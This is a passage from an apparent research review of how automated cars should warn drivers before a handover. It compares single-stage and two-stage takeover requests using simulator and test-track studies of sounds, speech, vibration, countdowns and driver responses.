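The 20-second alert mentioned earlier comes from a 2017 simulator study by van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*. In half of the drives, the 24 participants also used a phone, either to transcribe a video lecture or to enter events in a calendar. A voice said "automation disabled" one second before the driver got control. In some drives, beeps also began 20 seconds before the handover. Each beep was 500 Hz and lasted 0.15 seconds. One version played bursts of three beeps at 20, 10 and 1 seconds before the handover. In the other, beeps played throughout, and the gap between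 them shrank from 1 second to 0.05 seconds.

| | No early sound | Bursts | Accelerating beeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road in the last 20 s, with the phone task | 23% | 49% | 54% |
| First input more than 0.6 s after the handover | 9 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Unsafe behaviour after the handover | 13 of 96 | 13 of 96 | 8 of 96 |

The comparison with no early sound makes both versions look better than they should, because drivers who heard no early sound had only one second's notice. Comparing the two sounds with each other is more useful to a designer. Drivers stopped using the phone significantly sooner with the accelerating beeps, but their gaze was similar with both sounds, and unsafe behaviour was too rare to show a clear pattern.

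Accelerating beeps sound like an alarm by the end, which makes it hard for the second warning in a two-stage design to sound more urgent. They would also be hard to bear for a full minute before a motorway exit. Bursts avoid both problems. Drivers also tended to look up after each burst, so repeating it could draw a driver's attention back to the road after they have returned to the phone.

Pace is a more dependable way to signal urgency than pitch, as online ratings of beeps suggest. In an experiment at Würzburg described below, the urgent tone was lower than the early one, at 750 Hz against 1,000 Hz, but it had three beeps instead of two, and they came faster.

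### Speech and wording

The participants in the 2017 study had practised with both sounds and knew that a handover would follow. A driver who hears three beeps in a new car might not know this, and a spoken message can explain the beeps.

In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues tested 17 drivers who were reading a magazine while a simulated car drove itself at 130 km/h. Twenty seconds before a stretch with confusing yellow lane markings, the car began a three-stage takeover request: a 7-second announcement, a 7-second soft request and a 6-second hard request. Every driver heard a tone with the announcement and saw the same display. In one of the two drives, a recorded voice added, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon."

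| Average time after the announcement began | Tone only | Tone and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s |
| At least one hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s |
| Magazine put away and both hands free | 9.12 s | 6.13 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s |

The tone was enough to make drivers look up. Speech sped up what they did next, though the difference in when they switched off the automation was not statistically significant. Only the drivers who heard the tone alone on their first drive did better with speech. Those who began with speech did about as well with the tone alone on their second drive, probably because they had already learned what the display meant. Speech may therefore be most useful in an owner's first few handovers, although a study with two takeovers per person cannot show how long drivers remember what they learned.

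The wording "please take over soon" also led drivers to switch the automation off with almost 12 seconds left on average, well before the hard request. That would suit a soft request, but a designer may not want it after a preparation request, when the driver should still be watching the traffic.

A preparation request should avoid the words "take over". If the first message is "take over soon" and the second is "take over now", a driver with a film playing has to catch the last word to tell them apart. Messages with different verbs, such as "watch the traffic" and "take over", are harder to confuse.

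A warning can also confuse drivers if it combines an order with a distant deadline. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), a simulator study of drivers waking from sleep, the car asked the driver to take over "promptly" and added that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A driver could reasonably act on either the request or the deadline. A two-stage warning can give the time left in the first message and the order in the second.

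### Giving the reason

The Würzburg announcement also told drivers why they had to take over. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what such information adds in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*. Their simulated car could not handle sharp curves or thick fog, and it often met a curve and some fog together, so the cause of a request was not obvious. One group of 15 people heard only "Take over! Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!" A third group heard the cause and then, after switching the automation back on, heard an explanation of the car's limit, such as that it cannot recognise lanes when visibility falls below 40 metres.

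After 13 trials, the car entered a sharp curve and gave no takeover request. The third group was the only one in which most people took over before the automation switched off, and it also had fewer collisions. On a later test of how well people understood the car's limits, the three groups' median scores were 9, 12 and 13 out of 13, respectively. Naming the cause improved understanding, but without the later explanation it did not lead to significantly earlier takeovers in the curve.

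These participants had no other task and could watch the road throughout, so the result may not apply to a driver who is watching a film. But it suggests that the warning should include a word or two about the cause, and that the full explanation can come later, when the driver has time to listen.

The warning should also state the cause briefly. Matsuo and colleagues cite an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which "crosswalk ahead" helped drivers avoid crashes more than "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians" did. "Crosswalk ahead" also worked better than "take over control".

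A second 2026 experiment, Chu, Lo and Huang's *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, shows why the final request should be simpler still. Forty people received single requests through a picture, seat vibration or both. Some requests were plain alerts, such as a red circle, while others showed which lane to take or where another car was approaching. When picture and vibration were combined, plain alerts produced the quickest reactions but also the most violent manoeuvres, with an average maximum acceleration of 9.1 metres per second squared. Information about the approaching car reduced that to 7.6.

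Chu and colleagues suggest a simple alert when time is short and more information when the driver has time to use it. Unlike a single request, a two-stage warning can do both by giving the information first and the simple alert second.

### Icons and colour

UN Regulation No. 157 requires the takeover request to include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, so the first warning, which asks the driver to prepare, should not show the same picture. An exit sign or a pair of eyes would fit better, though this is a matter of judgement.

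The choice of colour is also largely a matter of judgement. The Würzburg display changed from blue to orange at the announcement, but every driver saw that change, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. Matsuo and colleagues describe a study by El Jouhri and colleagues in which coloured ambient light improved drivers' understanding and helped them react faster compared with sound alone. That supports adding a light but does not establish which colour to use. Amber for the first warning and red for the second would at least follow a convention drivers know from traffic lights and dashboards.

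### Vibration

Seat vibration is appealing for the first warning because it is quiet and does not interfere with watching a film. Pandey's doctoral thesis, *Buzz Buzz* (2021), cites research in which people found a vibrating seat less annoying than a sound.

In Pandey's experiment, people played the phone game *Fruit Ninja* while a simulated car drove itself. Some felt vibration patterns that stood for events on the road. They answered more questions about the road correctly than people without the patterns and looked up less often.

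Pandey used vibration alone so that drivers would be less likely to mistake the patterns for a takeover request, which usually combines several signals. This reasoning is plausible, but it is based on how other researchers design their requests, not on a test of whether drivers confuse the two. It would also fail in a car that uses vibration for both the patterns and the request, and No. 157 requires a signal the driver can feel within four seconds of the takeover request.

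The result also suggests that vibration is less suitable as a first warning. Pandey wanted to keep players informed without interrupting their game, but a preparation request has to interrupt it. Designers can keep vibration for the second warning, where it helps. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, drivers began to steer after an average of 2.13 seconds with a picture and vibration together, compared with 2.50 seconds with the picture alone and 2.55 seconds with vibration alone.

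The vibration pattern should be simple. When vibration was the only cue for which way to steer, drivers took 2.94 seconds. Some participants had trouble feeling the vibration, so it should not be the only signal.

### Countdowns and the screen in use

A countdown fills the interval between the two warnings. Holländer and Pfleging, in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, compared two kinds of countdown with none. Their 24 participants approached a motorway exit while chatting, correcting an email or watching a video, on either a phone or the car's centre screen. The countdown appeared beside the task, as either a red bar that shrank with the distance left or a number that counted down the seconds. Each approach ended with a takeover request, given as beeps and a message in the head-up display.

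Neither countdown significantly changed how quickly people responded to that request. In the paper's chart, ideal driving was more common with a countdown than without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The countdown in the Japanese AIST experiment worked better, but it came with an instruction to watch the road. The AIST drivers also had to change lanes in traffic, whereas the motorway in the other study was empty, so well-prepared drivers had little chance to perform better.

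A countdown can show seconds or metres. Seconds are probably safer for an exit, because people in Tan and Zhang's experiment judged their distance from one very poorly.

The countdown should run to the takeover request, so that zero means "take over". If it runs to the exit, a driver may think it is safe to wait until the end.

It makes sense to show the countdown on the phone or screen the driver is using, because the driver is already looking there. But Holländer and Pfleging always put the task and the countdown on the same device, so their study did not test whether this works better than a countdown on the dashboard. Four participants said they had ignored the number completely, even though it was on the device they were using.

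A connected phone could also hold back calls and messages from the first warning onwards, mainly because a driver might answer them. The interruption itself may matter less. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory task with videos of a car. A cue that told people which action to prepare made them 50 milliseconds faster than a vague one, but only 37 milliseconds faster if a word puzzle interrupted them after the cue. That 13-millisecond difference is trivial on the road.

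### What drivers prefer and what helps them respond

In *Drivers' Individual Design Preferences of Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Driving*, Brandenburg and Epple (2019) asked 53 people online to imagine texting in an automated car and to judge eight film clips of takeover requests. The requests had one step or two, used a tone or speech, and showed text with or without a pictogram. In the two-step requests, the first message warned of roadworks ahead and told the driver to take over soon, and the second told the driver to take over now.

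Respondents rated the two-step designs 8 to 14 points higher than the single-step ones, on scales from 0 to 100, for being intuitive, useful, attractive and suitably informative. They most liked a two-step design with speech and plain text, and least liked a single-step design with a tone, text and a pictogram.

The one-step clips gave only the final order and did not mention the roadworks. People may therefore have liked the two-step clips for the explanation or the longer notice, rather than for the second step itself. Brandenburg and Epple also calculate that any visual display makes a design less appealing, but all eight designs showed text, so the survey could not test a request without text.

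Participants in this survey did not drive, and Brandenburg and Epple warn that what drivers prefer is not necessarily safe. They cite an earlier driving study by Epple and colleagues in which drivers also reacted faster to speech than to text with a beep. In other studies, drivers' preferences matched their responses less closely.

| Choice | What people preferred | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
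| Speech with a tone, or a tone alone | Speech: 16 of 17 (Forster and colleagues) | Hands on the wheel 2.2 s sooner with speech |
| Accelerating beeps or bursts | 12 each (van der Heiden and colleagues) | Stopped using the phone sooner with accelerating beeps |
| Shrinking bar, number or neither | Bar 18, number 5, neither 1 (Holländer and Pfleging) | No significant difference in response time |
| Text with or without a pictogram | Text alone ranked higher (Brandenburg and Epple) | Not tested |

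Preferences still matter, because a driver who finds a warning unpleasant may turn it off or stop using the automation. Some participants who liked the bar said they could follow it from the corner of their eye, and two people found the number stressful. If two signals work equally well, the designer can choose the more popular one.

### A signal set for a motorway exit

The warnings below are for a car travelling at 130 km/h whose driver may have to change lanes to reach the exit. The takeover request comes 20 seconds, or 722 metres, before the exit. This is slightly more time than the car needs to wait ten seconds and then brake gently to a stop. A preparation request comes one minute earlier, about 2.9 km before the exit.

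| Time before the exit | Signal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80 s: first warning | Three 500 Hz beeps | Evidence: bursts drew eyes to the road, though in a test with 20 s to go |
| | Voice: "Exit ahead. You drive in one minute. Put everything down and watch the traffic." | Evidence for speech and for telling drivers to prepare; the exact words are a judgement |
| | Amber exit sign with the text "Car still driving" | Judgement |
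| | Shrinking bar on the dashboard and on the screen in use | Preference; no proven effect on response time |
| | Connected phone holds calls and messages | Mostly judgement |
| 50 s | The three beeps again, and "Thirty seconds" | Evidence: AIST's version with a precise time, an alert at 30 s and a countdown |
| 25 to 20 s | Numbers from five to one beside the bar | Evidence: the same AIST version |
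| 20 s: second warning | Rapid beeps and a brisk "Take over now" | Evidence: people rate faster beeps and faster speech as more urgent |
| | Red picture of hands on a wheel | The picture is a legal requirement; red is a judgement |
| 16 s at the latest, if the request is still on | Simple seat vibration and louder beeps | Legal requirement to escalate; evidence that adding vibration to a picture speeds up the response |

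Starting the vibration with the takeover request would probably make drivers react sooner. Delaying it reflects a judgement that, with 20 seconds left, a smooth start matters more than reacting a fraction of a second earlier. Plain alerts with vibration led to the most abrupt manoeuvres.

Drivers who cannot hear the beeps need warnings they can see or feel. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, half of the participants wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise, and they responded to pictures and vibration about as well as the other half. For drivers who cannot hear, the car could use one long, slow vibration for the first warning and rapid pulses from the start of the second. Researchers would need to test whether people can tell the two apart while absorbed in a game.

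The set would also need changes for an uncertain takeover, such as on a stretch where the lane markings may disappear. A countdown would be misleading because there may be no handover. The voice message should name the cause and ask the driver to watch the road, as in "Lane markings unclear. Please monitor." If the markings return, a short, calm sound should signal that the driver no longer needs to watch the road.

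## Do two warnings work better than one

In most direct comparisons, drivers did better with two warnings than with one. But the first of the two usually came earlier than the single warning, so the benefit may come from the extra notice rather than from splitting the warning into stages. In one test-track experiment, drivers got the same total notice with one warning or two, and they took the wheel no sooner with two.

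### A monitoring request before a pedestrian crossing

The most detailed comparison covers a situation in which the driver may or may not need to take over. Lu and colleagues, who designed the monitoring request for pedestrian crossings, tested it on 41 people in a driving simulator in Munich and analysed the results of 38. The participants played *Angry Birds* or *Candy Crush* on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h.

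Each drive included five crossings. At two of them, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a lorry. The car gave a takeover request as soon as the first pedestrian came into view, 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. In one drive, participants also got a monitoring request 12 seconds before every crossing. In the other, they got only the takeover requests. The researchers varied which drive came first.

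| Average | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road, after the first alert | 1.85 s | 1.76 s |
| Hands on the wheel, relative to the takeover request | 0.38 s before | 2.64 s after |
| Start of braking, after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.42 m/s² | 8.72 m/s² |
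| Workload, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 20.6 | 26.5 |

The differences in the first look and the hardest braking were not statistically significant, but the other four were. Drivers who got both warnings started braking 0.44 seconds sooner, enough time for the car to travel about 6 metres. Lu and colleagues calculate that braking hard for that extra time would take another 13 km/h off the car's speed, which could decide whether a pedestrian survives. The only collision in either drive, though, happened because a driver deliberately did not brake, to find out whether the car would.

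The monitoring request got drivers to look up, and in 61 of the 68 cases with usable eye-tracking data, they still had their eyes on the road when the takeover request came. In the other seven, they had looked up and then gone back to the game, even though the two requests were only 7 seconds apart.

Drivers also rarely mistook the monitoring request for an order to take over, braking at only 1 of 114 crossings without pedestrians. A monitoring request that regularly made people brake would lose its main advantage over an early takeover request.

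Of the 38 participants, 31 preferred the system with both warnings. They also rated it more useful and satisfying, and had more confidence in it. But the alternative was a single request with 5 seconds left, a time the researchers chose because it was demanding. Participants may simply have preferred more notice, whether it came as one warning or two.

Drivers in the experiment probably found it easy to take the monitoring request seriously, because pedestrians appeared at two out of five crossings and each drive lasted about 14 minutes. On an ordinary commute, drivers might get the request many times before anyone stepped into the road.

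### When the second warning did not come

After these two drives, every participant did a third, in which the car gave monitoring requests but no takeover request. The first two crossings were empty. At the last one, pedestrians stepped out 7 seconds after the monitoring request, and the car gave no further warning, as might happen if its sensors had missed them.

Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The researchers had told participants that this request would come only if the car detected the danger.

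The other 35 braked, but later and harder than before:

| Average | First pedestrians, both warnings | Second pedestrians, both warnings | Pedestrians with no takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of braking, after the pedestrians appeared | 2.06 s | 1.82 s | 2.37 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.84 m/s² | 8.00 m/s² | 9.10 m/s² |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.75 s | 2.91 s | 1.98 s |

Drivers had braked sooner the second time they met pedestrians, so practice should have helped them in the last drive too. Lu and colleagues suggest that the drivers had learned to respond to the takeover request rather than to the pedestrians.

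Comparing all three drives supports this explanation. Drivers started braking after 2.37 seconds when they got only a monitoring request and after 2.30 seconds when they got only a takeover request, although most of them then had to look up from a game. Seven seconds of watching do not seem to have helped drivers brake sooner when no second alert followed. The minimum time to collision was also shorter with only a monitoring request, at 1.98 seconds against 2.56. Part of that gap may have arisen because the automation switched off at the takeover request and the car began to slow slightly. Lu and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, and the drive without a takeover request always came last.

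Gold and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where drivers did nothing in almost a third of the cases in which they were only watching. A monitoring request seems to prepare drivers to respond to a takeover request, but it is a poor safeguard if the car fails to give one.

### When a takeover always follows

In the crossing experiment, drivers did not have to take over after most monitoring requests. Other researchers have compared one warning with several in situations where the driver always has to take over.

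In 2021, Ma, Zhang and colleagues, whose group also studied the intervals between warnings, compared single-stage and two-stage warnings in a simulator study of 32 drivers, who either played Tetris or monitored the automation. With two-stage warnings, the drivers had better situation awareness, showed fewer physical signs of stress, took over better and rated the system more acceptable.

Ma and colleagues see two-stage warnings as promising for connected vehicles, which can receive information about a hazard from other vehicles or from the road. This information makes the first warning possible, but it could also allow a single takeover request to be given earlier. If the two-stage drivers in the experiment were told of the hazard sooner than the others, the result does not show whether two warnings work better than a single request given equally early.

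Two papers from Pennsylvania State University concern motorway exits. In *When there is no rush to take over*, the three-stage request that sped up takeovers also increased drivers' trust and reduced their mental workload. The experiment compared requests that used speech, moving images or both.

The benefits were largest for women and for drivers who started to take over only at the last stage, the command. The result for late responders is plausible, because a driver who acts on the first message has little need for the later ones. But with only 32 participants, both subgroups were small, and the late responders were self-selected.

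The 2023 paper *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* used four multi-stage warning designs to signal urgency rather than to give earlier notice, because drivers can otherwise misjudge a long lead time. Each of the 32 participants took over at 12 exits, and the analysis identified eight strategies for dividing attention and taking over.

These experiments would be the best evidence that staging itself helps if the single request came as early as the first staged message. However, it would be safer to count them as one result, because both papers describe 32 people leaving a motorway in a simulator, and these may well be the same people.

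### The same 30 seconds, with and without stages

The experiment that gave drivers equal notice is one of three in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), a report for NHTSA. All three used prototype cars on closed tracks, with other vehicles driving nearby.

In the first study, 25 people spent 90 minutes in a Level 2 car. An experimenter handed them cards with tasks to do on a tablet, such as sending an email or looking up an answer online. The car alerted them 18 times, always with the words "take steering" on a display and a coloured light. The cautionary alert showed a yellow light for about 30 seconds, the imminent alert flashed red for the same time, and the staged alert showed yellow for 10 seconds and then flashed red for 20. Half of the alerts of each kind also vibrated the seat.

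| Average time to take the wheel | Cautionary: yellow | Imminent: flashing red | Staged: yellow, then flashing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and text only | 6.3 s | 2.9 s | 5.3 s |
| Light, text and seat vibration | 1.1 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |

Without vibration, drivers took the wheel significantly sooner when the light was red from the start than when it stayed yellow. With the staged alert, their times fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Vibration mattered far more than staging, and when it was added, all three alerts worked about equally well.

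This is weaker evidence against two-stage warnings than it may seem. From the first second, the display showed an instruction to take the wheel, so the staged alert was a single takeover request that grew stronger, like the one UN Regulation No. 157 requires. It gave drivers no period to prepare. Drivers also reacted within the first 10 seconds to 120 of the 130 staged alerts analysed, so most had responded before the light turned red. The researchers timed how soon drivers took the wheel, which people often do before they understand the traffic.

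There is slight evidence that escalation helps when the first signal is weak. In 18 cases, drivers looked up but did not take the wheel. All 18 followed a cautionary alert, and 15 of those alerts had no vibration. This never happened with the staged alerts in the analysis. But Blanco and colleagues excluded 22 staged alerts, mostly because the prototype failed before the driver had taken control, and some of those drivers may have been ignoring the alert.

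### Taking over in 17 seconds or in 2

Blanco and colleagues' third experiment had a first stage that asked only for preparation. Another 25 people rode in a car that simulated Level 3 driving at up to 72 km/h. They could watch films, play games or use their own phones. The staged alert had four phases and lasted up to 50 seconds:

| Time since the first alert | Signal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 s | A short tone, a message to prepare for manual control, and a countdown |
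| 20 to 30 s | A voice and an animation: "please turn off autodrive" |
| 30 to 40 s | A repeated tone and an orange display: "turn off autodrive now" |
| 40 to 50 s | An urgent repeated tone, a red display with the same words, and automatic braking |

The single-stage alert consisted of only the last of these phases, so it gave drivers just 10 seconds' warning. Each driver got it twice, once with no visible cause and once when the car ahead swerved to reveal a cardboard box in the lane. Each driver also got the staged alert once, with no hazard on the road.

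Drivers took control an average of 17.0 seconds after the staged alert began, compared with 2.3 seconds after the single-stage alert when there was no visible cause and 2.1 seconds when the cause was a visible box. With the staged alert, 14 of the 25 drivers took over during the phase meant only for preparing, and the other 11 did so in the next phase, before the orange display appeared.

The slower takeovers were no worse, and on average drivers had control 23 seconds before the red alarm would have sounded. Most drivers turned the automation off with a steering-wheel button after the staged alert and with the brake pedal after the single-stage one. Pressing the button avoids sudden braking in front of other traffic, but drivers may have chosen it because the staged alert's animation showed it.

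Blanco and colleagues suggest that many drivers used the extra time to finish what they were doing, and eye tracking suggests they also spent much of it looking up. Across all three kinds of alert, drivers looked at the road, the mirrors or the car's displays for 88% of the time between the alert and the takeover, compared with 38% before the alert. The lowest figure for any single takeover was 53%. These figures include time spent looking at the displays, so some drivers may have been watching the countdown rather than the traffic.

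The experiment does not show whether the longer preparation led to better driving. The box never appeared after a staged alert, so the researchers could not compare how drivers avoided it.

### Why drivers may wait for the next alert

From the three experiments, Blanco and colleagues drew two possible reasons why a driver might not respond to an early warning. In the first, which they call "primary task reversal", a phone task takes full priority and driving becomes the distraction, so the driver may ignore alerts until the task is finished, possibly for minutes. *Moving Ahead with Vehicle Automation*, a presentation of the findings (Blanco, 2015), describes such drivers as feeling obliged to finish the other task first.

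The third experiment is weak evidence for this idea. Blanco and colleagues point to the drivers who did not take over during the first 20 seconds, but those drivers had been asked only to prepare and could see how much time was left. In the other two experiments, an experimenter gave drivers tasks with clear goals, which would make people want to finish them. The New Hampshire driving game is better evidence, because some students started a new round after the first alert even though they had reached a natural stopping point.

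The other idea, "alert annoyance habituation", is that drivers get used to mild alerts and start waiting for stronger ones. It comes mainly from the second experiment, in which 56 people rode in a Level 2 car for three one-hour sessions. For two of the three groups, the car showed a light after the driver had looked away for 2 seconds in one group and 7 seconds in the other. Five seconds later it added a seat vibration, and 5 seconds after that, a sound that continued until the driver took the wheel.

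The researchers had added the sound because people in a pilot test were not responding to the gentler prompts. Even so, drivers' average response time rose from 2.4 seconds in the first session to 3.0 in the second and third. Some learned to wait for the vibration, and some let the sound continue while they finished a task. Blanco and colleagues compare this to ignoring a low-fuel light when you know you can drive for several more minutes.

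The rise of 0.6 seconds is small, and the researchers hypothesise that it came from habituation. Because the prompts came while the car was driving properly, drivers may have learned that nothing went wrong when they ignored them. This is more likely to happen with monitoring requests, which usually aren't followed by a takeover, than with preparation requests before a motorway exit, which always are.

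A gentle first warning suits the time available, but Blanco argues that drivers treat their other task as more urgent when an alert conveys little urgency. Waiting for the second warning can be dangerous if that warning leaves too little time to take over. In a driving study by Epple and colleagues, many drivers waited for the second step of a takeover request, and more crashes resulted.

The second experiment also shows how much drivers can come to depend on an alert. When the car drifted out of its lane without one, an experimenter had to tell 23 of 49 drivers to take the wheel, compared with 1 of 54 when there was an alert. Like the crashes in Lu and colleagues' last drive, this is a reason to doubt that drivers will notice a problem the car has missed.

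### Which alert starts the clock

In the crossing experiment, timing drivers from the second alert made their responses to the two-stage warning look much faster. Drivers who got both warnings had their hands on the wheel 0.38 seconds before the takeover request, about 3 seconds sooner than drivers who got only that request. But the monitoring request came 7 seconds before the takeover request, so drivers who got both warnings took 6.62 seconds from the first alert to put their hands on the wheel.

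| Average | Two warnings, timed from the takeover request | Two warnings, timed from the monitoring request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 5.15 s before | 1.85 s after | 1.76 s after |
| Hands on the wheel | 0.38 s before | 6.62 s after | 2.64 s after |
| Start of braking | 1.86 s after | 8.86 s after | 2.30 s after |

Timing drivers from the first alert can be just as misleading. That alert, the monitoring request, did not ask them to hold the wheel, and they had no reason to brake until someone stepped out. The takeover request is the better starting point for measuring braking, because it came when the first pedestrian appeared, but the time from the first alert shows how long drivers took to get ready.

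The result of the third test-track experiment also depends on which alert the takeover is timed from. Drivers took control 17 seconds after the warning began, which was 23 seconds before the urgent alarm. The first figure makes the staged alert look slow, and the second makes it look very safe.

The time drivers had left before the hazard and their minimum time to collision are better measures to compare, since neither depends on which alert the timing starts from. With the monitoring request, drivers' hands reached the wheel 3 seconds sooner, but their minimum time to collision improved by only 0.27 seconds.

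### Extra stages or extra notice

Even with a fair measure, the amount of notice drivers get can still differ. In three of the four comparisons below, drivers with the staged warning had at least twice as much time from the first alert as drivers with a single warning.

| Comparison | Notice with one stage | Notice with several stages | Main difference with several stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues, Level 2 car | about 30 s | about 30 s | No faster at taking the wheel |
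| Blanco and colleagues, Level 3 car | 10 s | 50 s | Took over later, but well before the urgent alarm |
| Lu and colleagues | 5 s | 12 s | Braked sooner, with a larger minimum time to collision |
| Van der Heiden and colleagues | 1 s | 20 s | Looked at the road more before the handover |

The advantage of two warnings over one late request has two parts:

total gain = gain from asking earlier + gain from splitting the warning

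The experiments with unequal notice measure only the combined effect of earlier notice and a second warning. To find the gain from splitting the warning, researchers would have to compare two warnings with a single request given as early as the first.

Earlier research suggests that giving a single takeover request sooner can help a lot by itself. In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who got the request 2 seconds sooner had about 1.2 seconds more time left when they first acted. In the crossing experiment, the monitoring request gave drivers 7 more seconds of notice, but they had only 0.44 seconds more time left when they braked.

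The comparison is rough because the hazards differed, and drivers at a crossing cannot brake for a pedestrian who has not yet appeared. But it shows that a single early request is a strong alternative to two warnings when the car can predict the handover. Evidence that two warnings work better than a single request with 5 seconds left does not show that they would work better than one with 12 seconds left.

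The unequal notice matters less at a pedestrian crossing. Most of the monitoring request's benefit may well come from the extra notice, but a single takeover request could have given that notice only by making drivers take over at all five crossings, including three where it was unnecessary.

For planned takeovers, the best clue comes from Hasegawa and colleagues. Their drivers did better when the first stage asked them to prepare, but not when it was only an announcement. Both designs had two stages, so the result does not show how drivers would have done with a single early request that also told them to watch the traffic before taking over.

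To test directly whether two warnings work better than one, researchers could give one group of drivers a single takeover request, with a stated deadline, 60 seconds before a motorway exit. A second group would get a preparation request at the same point and a takeover request 15 seconds before the exit. Both groups would have 60 seconds' notice, so earlier notice could not explain any difference in how well they changed lanes.

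## How two-stage warnings go wrong

Some failures of a two-stage warning come from having two stages, and designers can often fix these by changing the timing or wording of the two warnings. Other failures would affect a single takeover request just as much, such as when the driver has fallen asleep or the car has missed a hazard.

| What goes wrong | Can it happen with a single-stage warning? | Where it matters most |
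|---|---|---|
| The driver waits for the second warning | Only if the request has a stronger step to wait for | Takeovers with little time left after the second warning |
| The driver goes back to the other task | Only if the request comes long before the deadline | Planned takeovers with a long interval |
| The driver takes over at the first warning, unprepared | Yes, any request can lead to a hasty takeover | Busy traffic |
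| Most first warnings lead nowhere | Yes, if the car requests a takeover at every doubtful place | Uncertain takeovers |
| The second warning never comes | Yes | Hazards the car fails to detect |
| Repetition dulls the signal | Yes | Frequent takeovers |
| The driver is drowsy or asleep | Yes | All takeovers, especially unplanned ones |

### Waiting for the second warning

Drivers who expect another alert have a reason to wait for it. Epple, Roche and Brandenburg (2018), in *The Sooner the Better*, studied a takeover request that began with a warning and ended with an alarm. The warning was a soft request, since drivers could take over at any time between it and the alarm. A substantial number took over only after the alarm, which led to more crashes. The situation became more critical the longer drivers took to react.

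These drivers used all the time the soft request offered, which was not necessarily careless. The alarm then probably left enough time for someone who was already prepared, but not for someone who was still busy. Because the drivers chose when to take over, some of the late ones may also have been slow to react to any warning.

Brandenburg and Epple cite an earlier simulator study by Walch and colleagues in which drivers preferred a two-step request to a single one but took longer to take over. The delay matters only if it leaves the driver too little time to handle the situation.

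Based on the driving data and interviews with the drivers, Epple and colleagues suggest giving the second warning earlier. Suppose the first warning comes 15 seconds before a hazard and the second comes 5 seconds before it. A driver who waits for the second and then takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond has 2.3 seconds left. Moving the second warning to 8 seconds before the hazard leaves that driver 5.3 seconds, but shortens the interval between the warnings from 10 seconds to 7. This change is worthwhile on a quiet road, where a driver who prepares promptly loses very little. Before a lane change in heavy traffic, giving both warnings earlier and keeping the 10-second interval would be better.

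In an uncertain takeover, the second warning often can't come earlier, because the car has to detect the hazard first. The car could instead slow down after the first warning to gain time.

The other remedy Epple and colleagues propose is a request with more than two steps, to build up the driver's situation awareness. This seems riskier, because each extra step gives drivers another alert to wait for, and Blanco and colleagues suspected that drivers learn to ignore mild alerts when stronger ones follow. Drivers in the 2018 study reacted faster to sound alone than to sound with a display, but UN Regulation No. 157 does not allow a takeover request to rely on sound alone.

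### Going back to the game

A long interval gives drivers more time to prepare, but also more time to lose interest in an uneventful road. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, studied video of the drivers in the pedestrian-crossing experiment. Every driver looked up after every monitoring request, but some watched only briefly and went back to the tablet game before the car had cancelled the request. Recording only whether drivers look up can miss these lapses.

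Drivers who look up after the first warning may look away again before the second, and this is more likely when the interval is longer. In the New Hampshire driving game, students returned to their laptops in 80% of handovers when they had 30 seconds. This may also explain why drivers in the simulator study of warning intervals responded more slowly after a 9-second interval. Researchers therefore need to record where drivers are looking when the second warning comes, as well as whether they looked up after the first.

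Shortening the interval between the two warnings is the obvious way to hold drivers' attention when they only have to avoid a simple hazard. Before a lane change, drivers need to watch the road for more than 20 seconds, so the car has to hold their attention in some other way. It could repeat the first warning halfway through the interval and count down the last seconds, as in the Japanese AIST experiment. It could also ask drivers to put their phones down, since a phone still in the hand is easier to go back to.

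If the driver goes back to the game after the first warning, the second has to come early enough for someone who has forgotten the first to take over.

### Taking over at the first warning

Some drivers take over as soon as they get the first warning. They may have misunderstood it, or they may prefer not to wait. On the American test track, more than half of the drivers took over when they were asked only to prepare for manual control. Drivers in the crossing experiment, who were told only to monitor, rarely acted too soon, so the wording may matter.

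Taking over early does little harm if the driver has already watched the traffic, but it is dangerous if the driver has only glanced up. It may also be unnecessary when it is uncertain whether a takeover will be needed.

Drivers who take over before the second warning can make a design look better than it is. If researchers measure takeover time from the second warning, a driver who took over 10 seconds before it has a takeover time of minus 10 seconds. A few such drivers would greatly improve the average, even if they drove badly. It is safer to count them separately and check how they drove in the first seconds after taking over.

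The remedy is mostly in the wording, because a Level 3 driver may take over at any time. The first warning can say that the car is still driving and that another message will follow. Promising another message suits a planned takeover, where that message is certain to come, but could be dangerous before an uncertain takeover, as the cases of missing warnings below suggest.

### When most first warnings lead nowhere

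Drivers learn that they can ignore a monitoring request that usually leads to nothing. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues describe experiments by Breznitz in which participants got a three-minute warning of an electric shock. They could pay to weaken the shock by pressing a pedal, but the experimenter then cancelled the shock. After repeated cancellations, fewer people pressed the pedal, and those who did pressed it later and less often.

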